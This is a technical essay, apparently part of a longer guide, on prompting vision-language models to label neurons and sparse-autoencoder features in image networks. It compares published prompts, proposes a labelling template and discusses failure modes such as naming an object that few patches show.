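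Explaining what the images are is more important, because a VLM may otherwise treat a mosaic as one picture and describe it as a collage. Surkov and colleagues explain the most, telling the VLM that the images come from a machine-learning model, that they activate one SAE feature, and that the visible regions in the masked copies are the active ones. A mosaic of patches needs a similar note about its grey gaps, numbers and enlarged pixels, so that the VLM doesn't mistake them for what the neuron responds to.

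Technical context in the prompt can end up in the label. Surkov and colleagues print 20 of their labels, including "Feature sensitivity focused on sneakers" and "Feature predominantly activated by visual representations of dresses". The useful parts are "sneakers" and "dresses", and the rest echoes the prompt. A human reader can ignore the extra words, but they could skew a test of the label that uses an image generator or a text-similarity score. It's safer to explain in everyday words how the images were chosen.

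Worked examples can leak into the labels in the same way. Bai and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 two example sets of captions, labeled "multicolored textiles" and "red-themed scenes". Its labels for neurons in the early layers of ResNet-50 include "dark-themed imagery", "blue-themed scenes" and "green-themed imagery". GPT-3.5 might have used this phrasing anyway, but the resemblance is a reason to be careful with examples. Stammer and colleagues forbid MAIA to mention the dogs, cats and grass from its instructions in a label unless they appear in the neuron's own images.

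### Common features, outliers and mixtures

Every prompt asks for what the images have in common, which should stop the VLM from describing them one by one. Cao and colleagues also tell the VLM that it need not caption every image. Meissen and colleagues ask for exactly one concept, which prevents a list of everything in the images. But if a polysemantic neuron's mosaic holds eight cat faces and eight car fronts, a VLM asked for one concept may name only "cat faces" or choose something broad enough to cover both, such as "symmetrical objects".

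A rule for outliers addresses a similar problem. If the VLM chooses a label to fit all sixteen patches, two odd ones can change the label from "bicycle wheels" to "round objects". Cao and colleagues tell the VLM that outliers exist and that it can ignore them if they don't fit the common theme. Bai and colleagues ask for a label that represents "most, not necessarily all" of the similarities. Their first worked example illustrates this with four captions that describe textured backgrounds and a fifth that describes a windmill.

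Permission to ignore outliers can also be too broad. Cao and colleagues don't set a minimum number of patches that a label must fit, so one that fits five and ignores eleven would technically follow their instructions. Surkov and colleagues are stricter and ask for what the majority of the images share. They also tell GPT-4o that the images with stronger activations "should give you the clearest clues", which would mislead it on features like the one for pale tissue, whose strongest images may be empty slides.

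MAIA's final instructions allow the VLM to join several concepts with "OR", though it receives these instructions only if it has given no answer after 25 rounds of experiments. Joining concepts is the most direct way to label a polysemantic neuron, but each added concept raises the label's coverage, so "dogs OR cars OR text" can fit almost any mosaic. Stammer and colleagues therefore allow a list only if the neuron responds to several distinct concepts. Their standard answer form also has an optional second label, but it doesn't specify whether this is for a second concept or a second guess at the same one. A researcher needs to know which, because "stripes or fences" could mean that the neuron responds to both or that the VLM was undecided between them.

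None of the four prompts lets the VLM answer that a neuron's images have nothing in common. When labelling a single neuron, Cao and colleagues and Meissen and colleagues both tell the VLM that a common feature exists, so a VLM that follows the prompt has to name one even for a meaningless set of patches. Cao and colleagues do allow the answer "There is no matches" in a separate prompt about how features from one layer combine into a feature of the next.

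Some of the labels that Meissen and colleagues list as failures seem to result from a prompt that gave the model no option to decline. Their prompt also included inactive images. One feature received the label "Neutral or Negative Facial Expressions", which is broad enough to cover many faces. When GPT-4.1 used this label to predict which new images would activate the feature, it scored 0.45, slightly worse than guessing.

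In a ResNet-50 trained to classify satellite images, Bai and colleagues found that "fishing" was the most common concept in the last group of layers, assigned to 41.65% of the neurons. Removing all of these neurons left the accuracy on every class the same to two decimal places. Bai and colleagues conclude that the neurons were irrelevant to the task. The neurons may instead never have activated, in which case they would all share the same arbitrary set of "top" images and therefore the same label. Researchers should discard inactive neurons before writing any prompt, and give the VLM the option of not labeling the others.

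### Wording and length of the label

Cao and colleagues forbid subjective words such as "powerful", "beautiful" and "scary". Two people can disagree about whether a photograph is scary, so such labels are hard to test. Surkov and colleagues have no such rule, and one of their labels is "Luxury kitchen interiors and designs". Someone checking that label would have to decide whether an ordinary kitchen counts.

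Cao and colleagues also tell the model to leave out "the context or the story behind the images". This should prevent labels like "a family enjoying a day at the beach" for a neuron that responds to sand. But some neurons respond to settings, especially in networks trained to classify scenes, and a strict reading would rule out correct labels for them. Elsewhere in the prompt, they accept "a specific object in a particular setting" as a possible feature. A clearer rule would let the model mention visible surroundings but forbid guesses about events, moods and purposes.

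Meissen and colleagues ask the VLM to avoid "minor details" and look for the main pattern. That helps if the VLM would otherwise describe a shared watermark or a bit of blur. But if a neuron responds to diagonal edges, the VLM may treat the edge itself as a minor detail, so this clause has to match the level of description the researcher wants. MAIA's final instructions, by contrast, call for more specific labels, such as "dogs running on the grass" rather than "dog". This discourages vague labels, but the label may include grass even if the neuron would activate without it.

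A length limit keeps the VLM from listing everything in the patches. Bai and colleagues allow one to five words, and Surkov and colleagues allow fifteen. Five is too few for some useful labels. One of MAIA's examples of a good label, "the blue sky background behind a bridge", has seven words. Cao and colleagues allow two full sentences, which leaves room for several claims, some of which may be true of the patches and others false. A limit of about twelve words seems a reasonable compromise.

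All four prompts have the VLM write a rationale before the label. A language model generates text from left to right, so the label can depend on the rationale only if the rationale comes first. This order gives the model a chance to compare patches before it produces a label. The rationale also lets the researcher check specific claims, such as "patches 3, 7 and 12 show spokes". However, it may not faithfully describe how the model reached its label, and an early mistake in it can carry through into the label.

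Stammer and colleagues also ask the model for a confidence score from 0 to 100 and a reason for it, such as how many images fit the description. The count is more useful than the score because the researcher can check it against the mosaic. A fixed answer format, such as the JSON fields that Meissen and colleagues specify, makes it easy to collect these answers for thousands of neurons.

### One call or a caption for each patch

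With a mosaic, one call is enough to get a label. Hoang and colleagues, for example, asked GPT-4V about a grid of images. The main alternative is to caption each image and then combine the captions, as Bai and colleagues did with BLIP and GPT-3.5. Before combining the captions, they had GPT-3.5 shorten each one and delete "any unnecessary details".

This shortening is risky because GPT-3.5 drops seemingly unnecessary details before comparing the captions. If ten captions describe different objects with a "diagonal pattern", the pattern may seem unnecessary in each one, even though it is the only thing they share. Small crops cause problems earlier, during captioning. Bai and colleagues show a neuron in ResNet-50's third group of layers whose crops were so narrow that BLIP was prone to spurious captions. Adding whole images made it clearer that the neuron responded to dogs.

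Bai and colleagues also tested how much the captions contribute. They gave GPT-3.5 the single word that CLIP matched best to each image, from a list of 20,000, instead of BLIP's sentences. For neurons in the final layer, where the right label is a class name, similarity to the right label fell only from 0.459 to 0.447. In intermediate layers, they found that single words made the labels much less expressive, probably because one word is often enough for an object but seldom for a texture or an arrangement of lines. By the same reasoning, a single call on the mosaic should help most in early and middle layers, where even a full caption may omit the relevant detail.

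The advantages of captioning are that the captioner receives every patch at full resolution, the number of patches has no practical limit, and one striking patch can't influence the description of the others. Stammer and colleagues, however, started MAIA from a written summary of the top four images because their local VLM could not fit the raw images into its context window along with everything else.

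A researcher can combine the two methods by getting the label from one call on the mosaic, then asking in a separate call for each patch whether the label fits. For sixteen patches this takes seventeen calls, and coverage is measured with the patches shown one at a time.

### Whether to reveal the layer or the classes

VLMs are trained on a lot of text about convolutional networks, including the finding that early layers detect edges and later ones detect objects. If the prompt includes the fact that a neuron is in the first layer, the VLM can produce the label "oriented edges" with little use of the patches. The label may well be right, but if the researcher then counts labels and finds that early layers contain edge detectors, the result is partly circular because the layer number influenced the labels. It is better to leave the layer number out of the prompt, even if the researcher uses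 it to choose between the low-level and object-level prompts.

Including the network's class names in the prompt carries a similar risk. About 120 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes are dog breeds, so a VLM given the list may interpret an ambiguous patch of brown fur as a dog. If all the patches come from images of one class, as in the work of Cao and colleagues, naming the class would be worse, since "bee" would be a plausible guess for any neuron described from bee images.

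Naming the type of image is less risky, and it may help with images that VLMs rarely encounter. In one prompt for satellite images, Bai and colleagues asked for labels related to landscapes, with a focus on colours, textures and patterns. They also told GPT-3.5 to "Be confident and do not be vague", which discourages it from reporting that it found nothing. Meissen and colleagues didn't name the type of image, and GPT-4.1 still gave tissue features labels such as "Hyaline cartilage matrix". A good default is to leave the image type out and add it only if the labels show that the VLM has misinterpreted the images.

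### Repeated runs

A VLM writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible token $i$ a score $\ell_i$, and the temperature $T$ controls how the scores become probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/T}}$$

As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches 1. Meissen and colleagues set the temperature to zero for GPT-4.1 and switched off random sampling for Qwen3-VL. This makes labels easier to reproduce, but it can hide a near tie. If "stripes" has a probability of 0.40 and "fence" has 0.38 at $T=1$, every run at zero will choose "stripes", and the researcher won't see that "fence" was nearly as likely.

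Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical answers from a hosted model, because small numerical differences can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely, and the provider may update the model. Some hosted models don't let users set the temperature. The researcher should record the model version and the full prompt with each label.

Meissen and colleagues ran their scoring five times on the face dataset, changing only the random choice of images. The average score had a standard deviation of 0.33 percentage points across runs, but this does not show whether GPT-4.1 would write the same labels again. An average over 512 features could also stay stable while many individual labels changed.

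The order of the patches is another possible source of variation. If the mosaic runs from the strongest patch to the weakest, the top-left tiles are also the most extreme, and a VLM that gives more weight to the first tiles will favour them. None of the four papers appears to test this with shuffled images. A researcher can do so by labelling the same mosaic at zero temperature in, say, five random orders. If the VLM also lists the patches that its label fits, the researcher can translate the tile numbers back to the original patches and compare the lists $A$ and $B$ from two runs:

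$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two lists of twelve patches with eleven in common give $11/13$, or about 0.85. A low value means the VLM found different things in the two runs. A high value doesn't prove that the two runs agree, because "dog" and "grass" can fit the same twelve patches. The researcher therefore has to compare the wording too.

If the runs disagree, the different labels can serve as candidates, like the five that Bai and colleagues compared using generated images. For 200 ResNet-50 neurons, choosing a label this way instead of always taking the first candidate raised the average human rating from 3.84 to 3.97 out of 5. It made no difference in the earliest group of layers, where Bai and colleagues suggest the candidates varied less.

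### A template

The following prompt is for a mosaic of sixteen patches. It combines the clauses that seem most useful, but nobody has tested it as a whole. The researcher replaces the words in capitals with the level of description.

> This image is a grid of sixteen numbered patches from different photographs. A computer program gave every patch a high score. The score may depend on one visual property, on two unrelated properties, or on nothing you can name. Ignore the grey gaps, the numbers, and any blur or blockiness from enlargement.
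>
> Find what the patches have in common. LEVEL OF DESCRIPTION.
>
> Some patches may not fit. Leave them out instead of making the label broader. Describe only what is visible, without guessing at moods, events or purposes.
>
> If the patches fall into two unrelated kinds, with at least five of each, give two labels. Otherwise, give one label if it fits at least ten patches. If neither applies, answer "no common feature". This is a perfectly good answer.
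>
> Reply in JSON with these fields, in this order:
> - "reasons": two or three sentences that refer to patches by number
> - "labels": a list of one or two labels of at most twelve words each, or "no common feature"
> - "fits": for each label, the numbers of the patches it fits
> - "does_not_fit": the numbers of the remaining patches

The template leaves out the role, the layer and the class names. It also has no worked examples, because the VLM might copy them. The two-label rule is stricter than an unrestricted "OR", because each label needs five patches of its own.

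The thresholds are a matter of judgement. Ten of sixteen patches is 63%, below the 75% coverage that most neurons exceeded when Zhou and colleagues had people write the labels. A researcher who wants fewer but more reliable labels could require twelve.

The option to decline needs testing, since a VLM may ignore it or use it too often. The researcher can run the prompt on perhaps fifty mosaics of randomly chosen patches, where "no common feature" is nearly always right, and on fifty whose patches share a known property, such as stripes or wheels. If the VLM labels twenty of the random mosaics, its false-positive rate is about 40%, and the researcher should raise the threshold or change the wording before labelling real neurons. If it declines to label many of the mosaics with a known property, the threshold is probably too high or the patches are too small to recognise.

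## Asking for low-level features or for objects

The prompt template has a slot for the level of description, and the clause that fills it can determine whether the model labels a neuron "yellow curved surface" or "banana". Both labels may fit the same patch, but they imply different responses to other images. For example, the fender of a yellow taxi should activate a neuron that responds to yellow curved surfaces but not one that responds to bananas.

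### Levels of description

Low-level labels describe how a patch looks without naming anything in it. Labels at the other levels name a part of an object, a whole object or a kind of place. For each level, the table gives an untested clause that fits the template's slot.

| Level | Example of a label | Clause for the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colour, edge and texture | "thin diagonal stripes" | "Describe only colours, brightness, edges, curves, textures and repeated patterns. Do not name any object or place. Words like 'furry' or 'woven' are fine." |
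| Object part | "bicycle wheel" | "Name the part of an object that the patches show. Name the whole object only if nearly all the patches show the same kind." |
| Object | "bicycle" | "Name the kind of object that the patches show. Be only as specific as the patches allow." |
| Scene | "kitchen" | "Name the kind of place that the patches show, not the single objects in it." |

The low-level clause allows "furry" because many textures have no name other than that of their material. Some features don't fit any of the four levels. For example, in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) labelled SAE features from the image encoders of two VLMs. One label was "Long, receding perspective created by converging lines", which is neither a surface property nor an object. For deep layers, it may be worth allowing depth and perspective in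 the low-level clause too.

A label's specificity has to be chosen separately from its level. "Zebra" and "animal" are both object-level labels, and "yellow" and "pale yellow with fine pits" are both low-level. Ferrando and colleagues tell the VLM to favour a more general interpretation, whereas MAIA's final instructions call for very specific labels. Given the same patches, the same VLM might answer "fruit" under the first instruction and "ripe bananas in a bunch" under the second.

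### Fixed and adaptive prompts

A low-level prompt uses only the clause about colours, edges and textures. An object-level prompt asks for an object or object part, or for a scene if the patches cover most of an image. An adaptive prompt describes the whole range and lets the VLM choose the level.

Cao and colleagues use an adaptive prompt that tells GPT-4o to detect "both simple and complex features". Their separate prompt about how features combine gives examples such as curves of several orientations forming a circle, or two edges forming an angle. GPT-4o could not have described the curves and edges if it had been given an object-level prompt.

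Ferrando and colleagues also use an adaptive prompt, in which the element to be described "may range from a low-level visual feature to a high-level abstract concept". They instruct the VLM to describe the element as an abstract concept if it is one, and otherwise to describe the visual patterns. It is unclear which instruction applies to an ordinary object like a banana.

An adaptive prompt needs only one call and no guess about the neuron's level. But neither prompt includes a rule for choosing when an object and a surface property both fit, so the VLM may choose whatever stands out in the photographs. Ferrando and colleagues found evidence of this by labelling each feature in two ways, using nearly the same prompt wording. In the first, they gave the VLM the five images that activated the feature most. In the second, called steering, they gave it a blank white image and added the feature's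 direction to the activations of its image encoder.

The comparison covered the 300 features whose two labels, one from steering and one from photographs, differed most in how well they matched the active regions of test images. When heat maps marked the active regions in the photographs, 125 of the 300 features got a background label from steering but an animal label from the photographs. The count was 125 with each VLM, Gemma 3 and InternVL3. For one feature, the photographs led to "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering led to a description of thin, tangled branches with berries. When masks hid the inactive regions, the count fell to 23 with Gemma 3 and 19 with InternVL3. These were the most extreme disagreements, so the share among all features is probably lower.

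Like masking, cropping to the receptive field should help by removing most of the surroundings. In deep layers, though, the crop can still contain both the bird and the branch, so an adaptive prompt is riskiest in the layers where objects are easiest to recognise.

Ferrando and colleagues also gave the steering prompt to Gemma 3 with a blank image and no added feature. The two smaller versions described an empty white space, but the largest described a "stylized depiction of a bird in flight". The researchers suggest that the unnatural input may explain this. The prompt may also have contributed, since it states that the image highlights an element and gives the VLM no option to answer that there is none.

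### A constructed example

Suppose a neuron's mosaic has sixteen patches of yellow, curved things: three bananas, six lemons, six curved panels of yellow taxis and one playground slide. This example and the answers in the table are invented, but the answers are plausible.

| Prompt | Plausible answer | Patches that fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low-level | "yellow surface with a curved edge" | 16 |
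| Object-level, with no minimum number of patches | "bananas" | 3 |
| Object-level, in the template | "yellow fruit" and "taxis" | 9 and 6 |
| Adaptive | "yellow curved objects, such as bananas" | 16 |

A VLM might answer "bananas" because a banana is the most familiar yellow, curved object. The template's ten-patch minimum rules out that answer, but its two-label option lets the VLM answer "yellow fruit" and "taxis". The neuron then looks polysemantic, even though one low-level property accounts for every patch. A researcher who ran only the object-level prompt on a whole layer and counted the neurons with two labels could therefore greatly overestimate how many are polysemantic.

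The adaptive answer is harder to use because it's unclear whether bananas are an example or part of the claim. A rule against examples in the label would prevent this ambiguity, but the template's twelve-word limit doesn't.

The labels also lead to different predictions about new images. The next table includes two broader labels, "yellow" and "curved edge", which also fit all sixteen patches.

| New image | "bananas" | "yellow fruit" | "yellow surface with a curved edge" | "yellow" | "curved edge" |
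| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ripe banana | high | high | high | high | high |
| Green banana | high | low | low | low | high |
| Lemon | low | high | high | high | high |
| Curved yellow taxi panel | low | low | high | high | high |
| Flat yellow wall | low | low | low | high | low |
| Blue slide | low | low | low | low | high |

A ripe banana is useless as a test because every label predicts a high activation for it. The flat wall and the blue slide help most in choosing between the three low-level labels. The mosaic isn't enough to choose between them because it contains nothing flat and yellow, or curved and another colour.

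The label "bananas" is precise but fits only three of the sixteen patches. "Yellow" fits all of them but may still be too broad. Removing a property from a label never reduces the number of patches it fits, so choosing labels by that number alone favours vague ones. This is a particular problem for low-level labels, because almost any set of patches shares some colour, brightness or smoothness.

### Breaking an object into attributes

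Stammer and colleagues tell MAIA to treat an object label such as "dog" as a starting hypothesis. Before it gives a final label, it has to work out which attribute of the object drives the activation. The prompt lists five:

- shape, whatever fills the outline
- texture or material, whatever the object
- colour
- the whole object or only a part, such as the ears
- the background or surrounding scene

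MAIA can edit images and measure the activation again. For example, it can remove the colour from a photograph, blur the texture while keeping the outline, or crop to a single part. It must explicitly rule out any attribute that the feature does not depend on.

A VLM that receives only a mosaic can't run these experiments, but it can identify which attributes the patches share. In the yellow mosaic, the texture varies from pitted lemon peel to glossy paint, so no single texture is necessary. The outlines vary too, although all are curved. Some patches show whole fruits and others show only parts of taxis, so the neuron doesn't need a complete object. The backgrounds range from market stalls to streets. The patches share only the yellow colour and the curve, so the mosaic doesn't show whether the neuron needs both or just one.

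The researcher can ask for this comparison in the template's "reasons" field by adding: "For colour, texture, shape, part and background, write whether it stays the same or varies across the patches." This is useful even with the object-level prompt. If the VLM answers "dogs" and reports that the breed and pose vary but the fur looks the same throughout, the neuron may respond to fur. In their prompt, Stammer and colleagues use nearly the same example for cases where MAIA can't edit images, and tell it to note that it hasn't tested the label experimentally.

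MAIA also receives figures on how concentrated the activation is within an image. One is the share of total activation in the most active tenth of positions, which is close to 1 for a sharp peak and about 0.1 for an even spread. The prompt suggests interpreting a sharp peak as an object or part, and a wide spread as a texture or a whole scene. Researchers can calculate the same figure from a convolutional neuron's activation map. It is only a rough guide, because a neuron that responds to red will also have a sharp peak on a photograph with one small red berry.

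These instructions do not always prevent an overly specific object label. MAIA named one feature "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet", but several of the feature's top images probably show chainsaw handles. Stammer and colleagues conclude that the active region consistently showed a mechanical fixture with a handle, and that the name was too specific. An object-part label such as "handle of a machine" would have fitted better.

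### The level to expect at each depth

A researcher who can run only one prompt per neuron could choose it by layer, using the low-level prompt for early layers and the object-level prompt for late ones. Several kinds of evidence support this rule of thumb, though most of it concerns whole layers rather than single channels.

The oldest evidence comes from Bau and colleagues, who used labelled images to find that colours and textures dominated in AlexNet's first two convolutional layers and that more detectors for objects and object parts appeared by the fifth. But the counts also depend on their labelled dataset, Broden, which has labels for far fewer colours and textures than objects and object parts.

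In *DeVil*, Dani, Rio-Torto and colleagues (2023) described layers without a list. They trained a small network to turn the activations of any layer into an input for a language model, which wrote a sentence about them. For a photograph of a zebra, the sentences from CLIP's convolutional version included "pattern" at layer 21, "animal" at layer 39 and "zebra" at layer 49. They also generated descriptions for a large set of captioned photographs and measured how the language changed with depth. In the table below, CIDEr measures how similar the descriptions are to the photographs' captions.

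| Layer | Adjectives | Verbs | Different words used | CIDEr |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21 | 6.89% | 5.90% | 3,374 | 34.6 |
| 39 | 6.69% | 6.43% | 4,395 | 54.1 |
| 49 | 6.30% | 6.66% | 5,228 | 71.2 |

The vocabulary grew by more than half between layers 21 and 49, while the share of adjectives fell only slightly. Dani and colleagues interpret this as a shift from simple attributes to objects, relations and actions. However, their network learned from captions of whole photographs, which mostly name objects. The vocabulary at layer 21 may be small partly because the network could recover little of a caption from that layer and defaulted to common words. The zebra example is more direct evidence of a change in level, but it is a single photograph.

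Dani and colleagues also compared their descriptions with the full 224-pixel-wide image and with crops from its centre that were 32, 64 and 128 pixels wide. Descriptions from layer 21 most often matched the 64-pixel crop best, and those from layer 49 most often matched the full image best. This is expected, because receptive fields grow with depth.

Cao and colleagues found in three networks that the top crops shift from small in early layers to large in late layers, which fits the same pattern. The large crops in late layers are better evidence than the small crops in early ones. Each image supplied only one full-size crop, and most of the available crops were quarter-size, so a neuron with no size preference would have about 83% small crops among its top patches.

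Crop size is also an imperfect measure of whether a feature is low-level or object-level. A quarter-size crop can contain a whole bird, and a full image can rank highly because it is green all over.

In *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, Mahaut and Baroni (2026) measured low-level properties directly. For each of 2,000 photographs, they calculated the share of pixels on edges, the warmth of the colours (the balance of red and blue) and the roughness of the texture. They took the 100 highest, 100 middle and 100 lowest images for each property, which gave nine categories. Then they measured how many of an image's ten nearest neighbours in a layer's activations shared at least one category with it. If the images were arranged randomly, 15.2% of neighbours would share one.

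In early layers, the share was above 48% in all four main models. It fell considerably in the later layers of the two trained to classify images, ConvNeXt (a convolutional network) and ViT (a transformer). It stayed high in DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, and in iGPT, which learned to predict the next pixel. DINOv2's late layers also grouped images by meaning, so they carried both kinds of information.

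Mahaut and Baroni suggest that a classifier can discard edges and colours once it has identified the object, whereas this information remains useful for what the other two models are trained to do. If so, the usual rule about depth works best for classifiers, and low-level labels should be more common in the late layers of networks trained in other ways. But the study measured the activations of whole layers on whole images, and a layer that groups images mainly by colour can still contain channels that respond to objects.

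### Late textures and early objects

Low-level features can appear late in a convolutional classifier. In an example from Cao and colleagues, neurons in ResNet-50's last convolutional block responded to green backgrounds and led the network to mistake other images for bees. A VLM given an object-level prompt would have to call these neurons "leaves" or decline to label them.

There is also a broader reason to expect textures in late layers. Researchers test what classifiers rely on with images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. The shape bias is

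$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{answers that match the shape}}{\text{answers that match the shape or the texture}}$$

*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) reports a shape bias of 96% for people but only 22% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Of the network's answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 78% followed the texture.

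If textures influence the final answer this much, some late neurons presumably respond to them. Sixteen patches of elephants may activate such a neuron because of their wrinkled grey skin, and the description "elephant" would still fit all sixteen. This is compatible with the results of Mahaut and Baroni, who measured only the overall roughness of an image. A late layer can lose information about overall roughness and still detect the texture of elephant skin.

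The opposite exception occurs when patches from early layers contain recognisable objects. A 40-pixel patch from conv3_3 in VGG-16 is large enough to show a bee, a printed letter or a distant face. If six of the sixteen patches show letters, the VLM may answer "text" for a neuron that responds to thin dark lines. Enlarging the patches makes this more likely because the letters then fill the tiles.

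Images grouped by low-level similarity can also show the same kind of object. Mahaut and Baroni show the nearest neighbours of a photograph of a dog in an early layer of each model. All have green, natural backgrounds, often a lawn. In ViT, several also show other four-legged animals, and many photographs of lawns include an animal. A VLM shown these images could easily answer "animals on grass" even if the layer had grouped them mainly by colour.

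In ConvNeXt, the information about a class doesn't increase smoothly with depth. Mahaut and Baroni trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations to detect one ImageNet class at a time. For pizza, accuracy reached 100% early in the network, dropped to 50% for several layers and later returned to 100% more than once. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, and they tested on a tenth of them, so the test set had only about five pictures of pizza. Some of the jumps may therefore be noise, but the same procedure gave much smoother results for iGPT and ViT. These results are a reason not to assume that every layer of a convolutional network is more object-like than the one before.

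### Whether the wording changes the answer

Using two prompts is worthwhile only if their wording affects what the VLM reports. Gavrikov and colleagues studied this with 1,200 images whose shape and texture came from different classes. They asked VLMs which of 16 classes best described each image, first with a neutral question and then with instructions that favoured one cue, such as "Identify the primary shape in the image." They also had a language model repeatedly rewrite the instructions to push the answers as far as possible towards shape or texture.

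With the neutral question, the VLMs' shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%. Different instructions could bring it as low as 49% or as high as 72% with little effect on accuracy. This matters because a VLM could also reach a high shape bias by answering wrongly wherever it would otherwise have followed the texture. Changing the task had less effect. The VLMs that could do both tasks had an average shape bias of 61.6% on the multiple-choice question and 63.9% when asked for a short description.

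Gavrikov and colleagues found that instructions to use texture often worked better than instructions to use shape. This is encouraging for low-level prompts, which have to draw the VLM's answer away from the object. They also found that the image encoders pass on both cues, but the language model tends to suppress one. A second prompt may therefore recover information missing from the first answer.

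Even at a shape bias of 49%, nearly half of the answers that matched either cue followed the shape. A low-level prompt that forbids object names may not stop the VLM from recognising the objects. For the yellow mosaic, it might answer "elongated yellow crescents", which names no object but describes the bananas and fits none of the lemons. The template's list of fitting patches helps to catch such answers, because it should then contain only three numbers.

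Unlike in neuron labelling, the VLMs in this experiment saw one image at a time and chose a class, so a model that relied on texture answered "elephant" rather than "grey and wrinkled". The models, which included GPT-4V and LLaVA, dated from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may follow instructions about visual cues more closely.

Researchers can check their own VLM with mosaics whose contents they know. For example, sixteen patches of zebras should produce "black and white stripes" with the low-level prompt and "zebras" with the object-level prompt. Sixteen patches of different striped things, such as shirts, awnings and crossings, should produce the same low-level label but "no common feature" at the object level. Twenty mosaics of each kind would show whether the VLM follows the instructions in the prompts. If it often answers "zebras" for the shirts and awnings, researchers should treat its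 object labels for real neurons with more caution.

### Running both prompts

The safest procedure is to run both prompts on every neuron. The two calls for a neuron should use the same mosaic, but each should start a new conversation so that the first answer can't influence the second. For AlexNet's convolutional neurons, this means 2,752 calls. The researcher can skip the object-level prompt where the patches are too small to show an object. In VGG-16, that probably covers the first four convolutional layers, whose receptive fields are at most 14 pixels wide.

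In the remaining layers, using both prompts also keeps the layer number from influencing the labels, so the answers can contradict the expected pattern.

The next step is to compare the two labels and the lists of patches that they fit.

| Low-level prompt | Object-level prompt | Next step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fits nearly all patches | "No common feature" | Keep the low-level label for now |
| "No common feature" | Fits nearly all patches | Keep the object label for now |
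| Fits nearly all patches | Fits nearly all patches | Test images that match only one label |
| Fits nearly all patches | Two labels, each for some of the patches | Test other objects that have the low-level property |
| Two labels, each for some of the patches | Two labels for the same two groups | Make a separate mosaic for each group |
| "No common feature" | "No common feature" | Leave the neuron unlabelled |

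If the VLM gives an object label but no low-level one, this suggests that the neuron responds to the object even when its appearance changes. "Dog" is a more plausible label when the patches show dogs of many colours, coats and poses than when they show sixteen golden retrievers on lawns. The lack of a low-level label is still weak evidence, since the VLM may have failed to detect a subtle texture.

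The hardest case is when both labels fit nearly every patch. Suppose the answers are "orange and black stripes" and "tigers". More tiger photographs won't help, because most of them match both labels. The researcher needs images that match only one, such as orange and black striped fabric, and tigers in black and white. There are four possible results:

- If only the fabric activates the neuron strongly, the low-level label is better.
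- If only the colourless tigers do, the object label is better.
- If both do, the neuron may respond to stripes of any colour, and the researcher should try a zebra.
- If neither does, the neuron may need the colour and the animal together, or something else that both labels leave out.

For the yellow mosaic, the object-level prompt gave "yellow fruit" and "taxis". Suitable images would show yellow curved things that are neither, such as a raincoat hood or a rubber duck. If these activate the neuron about as strongly as the lemons do, one low-level label can replace the two object labels. If they don't, the neuron may be polysemantic.

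The feature should be about the same size in pixels in the test images as in the original patches. Using several images of each kind also helps, because a single fabric image may also differ from a tiger image in contrast or sharpness.

Some pairs of labels are too close to separate with photographs. A late neuron that responds to elephants may be responding to the whole animal or only to its skin, and photographs that show one without the other are hard to find. An image editor can help by changing the texture while keeping the outline. Without one, the researcher can record both labels as possible, for example as "elephants, or their wrinkled grey skin".

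## Objects named from a few patches, and other wrong labels

Many wrong labels don't fit most of the patches in the mosaic, so a researcher can catch them by checking those patches. Others fit every patch but still misdescribe the neuron, and the researcher needs patches from outside the mosaic to find them.

### How often labels fail

No published error rate seems to exist for labels that VLMs write from mosaics of patches. The nearest evidence is in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which tested labels from earlier methods on neurons in the next-to-last layer of ResNet-50. The researchers used an image generator to make pictures from each label, then measured the share that activated the neuron more strongly than 99% of the probing set did. That share averaged 45% for Network Dissection, 46% for MILAN, 51% for Describe-and-Dissect and 58% for CLIP-Dissect with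 a list of 3,000 common words.

Random images from the probing set would pass this test about 1% of the time, so the labels are far better than chance. About half of the pictures failed, but some of their labels may be correct, because a correct label can produce poor pictures. CLIP-Dissect scored 57% on a network trained on photographs of places but only 43% on one trained on satellite images, which the generator rendered poorly.

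Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, used a different test on neurons in LLaVA, a VLM. GPT-4o labelled 800 neurons that respond mainly to images, using five strongly activating images for each. A segmentation model then outlined whatever fitted the label in other images, and the researchers compared the outlines with the real activations. The average correlation was 0.160, where 1 is a perfect match. When GPT-4o wrote its labels from five random images instead, the correlation was 0.140, so the top images helped only a little. However, the segmentation model marks each position as either inside or outside an object, so a correct label for a texture could score close to zero.

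### An object in only a few patches

Over-naming means labelling a neuron with a recognisable object that only a few patches show, such as "bananas" for the yellow mosaic. None of the researchers cited here appear to have counted how often this happens. The closest documented case is MAIA's label "gas-station fuel nozzle" for a feature whose top images probably include several chainsaw handles.

One possible cause is that VLMs learn from captions, which mostly name objects, so they may give an object name even when a colour or texture fits better. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) provides some indirect evidence. It compares three VLMs with the same image encoder but different language models, using photographs in which another VLM had reported an object that wasn't there. The three repeated the mistake on 49%, 31% and 26% of the photographs, so the language model affects how readily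 a VLM reports an object. But these VLMs were answering yes-or-no questions about an object, not choosing a name for a set of patches.

Salience is a second possible explanation, since a banana is easier to notice than the curve of its edge. The best evidence comes from Ferrando and colleagues, whose VLMs labeled far fewer background features as animals once masks hid the inactive regions. But the animals may have appeared in most of the photographs, so the experiment doesn't show that a VLM will name an object that appears in only three of sixteen patches.

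The prompt may also contribute to wrong labels. In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) showed VLMs a grid of nine images and asked for exactly three concepts, each present in all nine. If the images share only one property, the VLM has to invent two more or name things that only some images show. This explanation is plausible but lacks a direct test, such as running the same prompt while allowing fewer concepts.

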